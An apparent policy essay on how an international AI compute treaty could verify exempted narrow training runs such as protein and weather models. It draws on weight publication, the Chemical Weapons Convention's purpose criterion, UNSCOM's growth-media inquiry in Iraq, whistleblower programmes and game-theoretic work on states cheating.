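I think the deterrent effect of publishing the weights is underrated. Once thousands of people have copies, the Prover cannot withdraw the weights, and researchers can examine them years later with methods that do not exist yet. A Prover must therefore worry about future tests as well as current ones. This deterrent is weaker for a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage before those tests arrive.

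### Costs and replies

The most serious risk of publishing weights is that someone will misuse a biological model. Wei and colleagues retrained Evo 2 and concluded that leaving dangerous data out of the training may not be enough to prevent this. A treaty could require publication for weather models, which give an attacker very little, and not for biological models. But carve-out runs in biology may be both the most dangerous to publish and the most important to check.

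Publication also destroys some commercial value. The loss may be modest for a model trained on public data, since a competitor could train its own protein model cheaply, apart from staff costs. Boltz-1 appeared about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, so withholding the weights did not protect DeepMind's lead for long. A treaty could also let companies delay publication, using the hash to confirm later that the file had not changed. Neither point helps a company whose model contains the results of expensive private measurements, or a hospital whose model might reveal patient records. Publishing the training data adds legal risks, because anyone can search the data for copyrighted or personal material. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data.

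Finally, publishing the weights lets others start from a trained model instead of from scratch. The MIRI draft would let anyone train such a model further with up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it, which is enough for about 170 billion tokens on the 10-billion-parameter protein model. This matters little if the declaration is true, because training on proteins first seems to help a model learn language about as much as training on random data does. But if the declaration is false, publication would give everyone the concealed general model, so inspectors should test the model before the Prover releases it.

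Publishing the training code poses a related problem because the code may contain methods that also make language models cheaper to train. The MIRI draft forbids publishing banned research, so requiring publication could conflict with it. In principle, the draft's list of approved techniques prevents this conflict by keeping new methods out of monitored runs.

### Release to inspectors alone

The MIRI draft already contains most of a compromise between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Officials of the technical body may test the checkpoints they request, including the final model, at the body's own facilities or in monitored data centres. Other states may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results. The Director-General can share more with those states, or with the public, if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

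This avoids most of the drawbacks of publication, but other countries would have to trust a summary. The draft is also unclear about what the United States and China would receive. Article X requires the technical body to give them all the information it receives or generates, while Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train. A Chinese company would want to know whether its weights count as information under Article X. The stated purpose of the tests is to decide whether the treaty's limits need revision, so the parties would have to add checking declarations as a second purpose.

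Intermediate arrangements could let more outsiders test the model without publishing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends full access for auditors before release, followed by release to progressively larger groups. Under a treaty, the technical body could hold the weights and let laboratories nominated by several governments each run their own tests on site and publish their conclusions. AlphaFold 3's request procedure already provides selective access, but the developer chooses who receives it. Under a treaty, someone other than the Prover would have to choose.

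## Documents, interviews and inspections as evidence of purpose

People testing the weights cannot tell from them why the Prover trained the model, no matter how many testers a treaty allows. Suppose two laboratories train the protein model with the same deterministic code, data and seeds on the same type of chip, and get bit-for-bit identical weights. One wants to design enzymes. The other wants to know whether a new update rule stays stable at 10 billion parameters, because it hopes to use the rule for a language model later. Both declarations could be true in all five respects described at the start.

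This is possible because little of the training code is specific to proteins. A developer can use a run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP to test an update rule, a number format or a way of dividing a model among chips at six times the largest scale that the MIRI draft leaves unreported. The results might not transfer perfectly to language models, since a method that works on short strings of amino acids can fail on long documents. There is no well-known case of a developer using a biology run to test methods for language models, but methods move between the fields. Evo 2's architecture, for example, was used earlier in a language model.

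*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that benign and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart. The list of approved techniques in the draft by Scher and colleagues reduces the problem, because a laboratory that is allowed to use only known methods has less to discover, though it could still learn to run those methods better. The Verifier needs evidence from outside a run to judge its purpose.

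### The purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with such chemicals by defining chemical weapons partly by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

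Inspectors can check the types and quantities of chemicals, though they cannot observe intentions. If a factory holds far more of a chemical than its stated product requires, its owner has to explain the excess. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets fixed limits for the most dangerous substances. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents and ricin, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

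The MIRI draft has fixed limits but no equivalent of the general purpose criterion. An equivalent rule could prohibit runs above the cap unless the operator intends them for a listed scientific purpose and the data, model and computation suit that purpose. GraphCast, for example, predicts the weather with 37 million parameters, so a weather institute that wanted to train a model 2,700 times as large would have to justify the size. Baker and colleagues propose a similar plausibility check, using the example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. At the lower rental price used earlier, $1 billion would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the draft's cap.

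This check can only catch large mismatches, because the need for computation can change much faster than a hospital's need for a chemical. ESM3 used about 25 times as much computation as the protein model before it, presumably for scientific reasons, and an inspector who rejected every sudden increase would have rejected it.

### Records that should agree

A real scientific project leaves records with many people, before and after the training run. The inspector can compare these records with each other and with the declaration.

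| Record | What an inspector would expect | Difficulty of faking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant proposal | A scientific question, budget and model size that match the declaration, dated before the run | Low, if the state controls the funding agency |
| Ethics approval | Permission for the patient records or hazardous sequences in the dataset | Low, if the review board is domestic |
| Hiring | Biologists or weather scientists alongside the AI engineers | Moderate, because specialists have careers that outsiders can trace |
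| Data licences | A licensor's copy that names the same data and permitted use | High, if the licensor is abroad |
| Laboratory partners | Experiments that test the model's predictions, and orders for the materials | High, because the experiments take months of real work |
| Planned publications | Drafts and test results, followed by papers that others can check | Moderate, since a weak paper is cheap but a reproducible result is not |
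| Later use | Scientists who use the model for years afterwards | High, but this evidence comes too late to stop the run |

A record is costly to fake if somebody outside the Prover's control holds a copy, or if producing it requires work that only a real project would justify. Its value depends on how much more often real projects have it than cover projects do:

odds of a cover after = odds before × P(record | cover) / P(record | real).

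Suppose the Verifier initially sees a 10% chance that the project is a cover. If 95% of real projects and 90% of covers have a grant proposal, seeing one lowers that chance only to 9.5%. If 80% of real projects but only 10% of covers have a partner with genuine experimental results, seeing those results instead lowers it from 10% to 1.4%. The Verifier cannot simply repeat the calculation for every document, because a ministry that forges one will probably forge the rest to match.

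Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits, which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They count these among the weaker methods because a Prover can forge accounts, although forgery becomes riskier when accountants can report it.

The Prover could commit to its project documents before training, as it does to its dataset, and open a single contract or hiring plan on request. This would stop the Prover from writing a document after an inspector asked for it, but it would not prove that the document was honest.

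Even if the records are complete and genuine and the enzyme project is real, its engineers may also be testing methods for language models. Signs of this would include a series of runs that differ only in their update rule, detailed measurements of training speed but few tests on proteins, or engineers who come from a language-model team and soon return to it. Honest protein developers also compare training methods, so these signs justify asking questions but not accusing the developer.

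### Growth media in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme and admitted only to a defensive research project with ten staff. UNSCOM challenged this account largely by examining purchases of growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons programme needs them in bulk.

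In April 1995, the United Nations (1995) published the inspectors' comparison of a purchase of growth media with Iraq's explanation for it. A government import division had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, which Iraq claimed was for hospital laboratories.

| | Hospital use | The 1988 purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1–1 kg, because an opened package spoils quickly | Drums of 25–100 kg |
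| Types | A wide range | A few, suited to growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria but not the ones hospitals used most |

At the declared rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted the hospitals at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years. Iraq described the quantity and packaging as a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about more purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had also kept buying its usual small packages, including a few kilograms of two media months after the import division had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two.

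Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing drums to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, none of the drums had gone to Baghdad or any other region without riots. Nobody had tried to replace the losses, although plenty of the same media remained in the country. Iraq had earlier produced documents showing deliveries to a health ministry store and regional health centres, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

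The inspectors applied similar reasoning to Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq presented as an animal feed plant. Its design included costly air filters, which a laboratory for infectious agents needs but an animal feed plant does not. Iraq called the plant one of the world's largest of its kind, yet had announced nothing about it publicly, and it had falsified the destination of a fermenter bought for the site. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of one building, Iraq said that page of the plans was lost. The United Nations (2005) later reported that Iraq had signed equipment contracts for Al Hakam in the names of other organisations. According to a separate account by the United Nations (2005), the division that imported the growth media was a front for the research centre behind the weapons programme.

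Much of the evidence came from outside Iraq. According to JTA, a news agency citing a newspaper report, UNSCOM wrote to a handful of governments in December 1994 to ask about sales of biological materials. Israel supplied copies of documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tonnes of growth media in the 1980s. The United Nations' later history of the inspections (2003) also mentions information from Iraq's former suppliers.

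In April 1995, UNSCOM concluded only that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and used some of them. The follow-up report in October, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), describes what happened next. On 1 July, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme that had produced biological agents in quantity, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, who had run the banned programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later, Iraq admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

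The comparison of tonnages therefore contributed to Iraq's first admission, and the defection contributed to the fuller one. Iraq had another motive to disclose, because it wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions and had linked its disclosures to progress on that. The comparison let UNSCOM ask a specific question that Iraq could not answer with its cover story, which made a general denial harder to maintain.

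A Prover who knows about such a comparison can falsify the figures so that they match. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had done this in its draft declaration of July 1995, by adjusting its production and consumption figures to account for the missing media. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. Figures that disagree are therefore stronger evidence of a violation than matching figures are of compliance.

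The import records also became less useful once Iraq no longer depended on imports. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth media. These media could have supported growing anthrax bacteria, but the group had no direct evidence that Iraq used them for this.

### Why data are harder to trace than growth media

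Inspectors can account for growth media because laboratories buy them from suppliers in measurable quantities, and the media are either used up or expire. When inspectors found only 22 of 39 tonnes, the missing 17 needed an explanation. A text collection leaves no such gap, because the Prover can copy it without a supplier's knowledge and delete the copy after training. Computing time is a closer equivalent, but accounting for it does not reveal what the model learned.

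UNSCOM also had far greater powers than a treaty inspectorate could expect. The Security Council had imposed its mandate on a defeated country, and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes a "go anywhere at anytime" aspect of that mandate. Even so, UNSCOM needed four years to obtain Iraq's first admission. By January 1999, several governments still had not answered its questions about Iraqi purchases (United Nations, 1999), and a week-long training run for a protein model would finish before most such replies arrived.

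Two of the methods still carry over. Inspectors can request records from outside suppliers, including data licensors and the companies that make DNA or proteins for a laboratory partner. They can also look for expensive features that the declared purpose does not need, like the air filters at Al Hakam. A protein project that licensed a large collection of English novels, or paid people to rate written answers, would need to explain why.

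### Interviews and whistleblowers

Documents may also contradict what the people on a project know. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence of compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, which let people report violations deliberately; interviews, in which staff may reveal violations by accident; and national intelligence agencies. All three rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. Developers publicly named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini.

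A protein project may have only about 20 staff. If each insider has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 94% with 287 insiders but 18% with 20. Baker and colleagues wrote about projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their case for these methods is weaker for small exempt runs. They also warn that AI systems may take over more of the work and leave fewer people to interview.

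For a whistleblower programme to work against a state, they propose several conditions.

- Staff meet the Verifier in person, in a building that the Verifier secures, because the Prover may be watching their computers and phones.
- The Prover sends relevant employees at regular intervals, and everyone stays equally long, so that a visit does not identify a whistleblower.
- Employees can read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Somebody who does not know about a violation may still notice that a statement is wrong.
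- The two sides agree in advance which questions the Verifier may ask. The Prover can later ask its employees whether the Verifier pressed them for trade secrets.
- Whistleblowers can receive money or asylum, but only after independent confirmation of what they reported, because rewards also attract false accusations.

For the third condition, the Prover could load its declaration onto a computer in a supervised room for the employee to read. Representatives of both sides would watch the employee but would not be able to see the screen. The Verifier would receive only a hash, which it would use to check that the employee read the same declaration the Prover submitted elsewhere.

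The US securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. For AI, Article 8 of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), a draft treaty, would require states to protect people who report unlawful or dangerous development.

Interviews are harder to rehearse when the questions concern everyday work. An inspector could separately ask a biologist and an engineer why the team chose a particular maximum sequence length, which early runs failed and who asked for the model. Both should know the answers if the project is real. Small disagreements are normal, so identical answers might suggest coaching.

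The main objection to interviews is that a state can choose, coach or threaten the people inspectors meet. The Verifier can check identities against publications and test whether people have the knowledge their jobs require, but people who pass these checks can still lie. In August 1995, Iraq's government said that Hussein Kamel, a defector, had ordered technical staff not to disclose important information to inspectors, and that senior leaders had known nothing. The government had an interest in blaming him, so its claim about senior leaders deserves little trust. Still, Iraqi staff had withheld the full story for four years, even though inspectors were in the country.

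Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, since a state might confine a violation to a few loyal people who all lie. The Iraqi case supports this more cautious view. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

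Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the Prover's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its information, and third countries cannot easily check a claim whose source is secret. The Israeli documents on growth media were more useful than most intelligence because they concerned a commercial sale, which a supplier could confirm.

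### More assurance exposes more secrets

Every interview and project file reveals more to the Verifier than whether the Prover complied. In an August 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, a national-security website, Daley argues that trying to solve one verification problem can make another worse. The essay opens with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The treaty the two countries eventually signed did not cover underground tests.

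According to Daley, verification can create a cycle of demands for access and limits on it. Access that gives one side more assurance may also expose the other side's secrets. Limiting access protects the secrets but leaves uncertainty about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI tools help inspectors detect violations, but they also help them infer other things from the same records, and a rival could analyse stored records again years later. Daley's examples of information that could reveal a laboratory's development schedule when combined with compliance reports include hiring and publications. Records of both would also support a declared scientific purpose.

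Daley proposes requiring filterability, meaning that the evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. A yes-or-no answer from a sealed evaluation facility could come close to this standard, but a conversation with an engineer cannot, even with an agreed list of questions.

This objection is weaker for narrow models than for the frontier training runs Daley has in mind, which may share a cluster with intelligence or military work. Daley cites research by Vaynman and Volpe on how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones, and how closely the two are integrated. Missile silos are separate from civilian industry, but the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A treaty can separate narrow runs from other AI work by moving them to their own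 cluster, with its own staff and files. Inspectors of a protein project would then learn little about the rest of the country's AI industry. A drug company would still have trade secrets to protect, and the engineers' general expertise would be harder to separate.

### Governments that cannot see their own AI industry

A government can open records to inspectors only if the records exist and it can find them. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, RAND, 2026) examines this problem using a game-theoretic model in which two states compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In the first stage, each state decides how strictly to oversee its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat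 in secret, until AGI arrives.

They conclude that a state whose AI industry is opaque even to its own government cannot prove that it is complying. Two states may both prefer restraint and still fail to achieve it, because each doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that wants to reach AGI first won't be deterred unless its cheating can be detected.

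Detection also deters less as AGI seems to approach, because less time remains to punish a cheat. As a simplified example, suppose the punishment is the loss of cooperation in every remaining year, and this loss totals nine times the gain from cheating when the states expect AGI in 20 years. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a 10% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating. If they expect AGI in two years, the same annual loss adds up to only 0.9 times the gain, and the required chance of detection rises to 53%.

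RAND recommends that states treat compute registries, licensing, facility audits and incident reporting as part of their security, because these create the evidence that restraint depends on. For narrow runs, a domestic licence could require the operator to file its project documents before training and keep them for later inspection. Daley's argument suggests that a national archive of AI projects would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. The government could reduce this risk by leaving the documents with each operator and storing only their hashes.

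The less transparent state determines whether mutual restraint is feasible, so Sytsma and Moon suggest that its rival consider helping it build oversight through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. Exempt narrow runs would be a comparatively safe place to start, because the files needed mostly concern proteins and weather.
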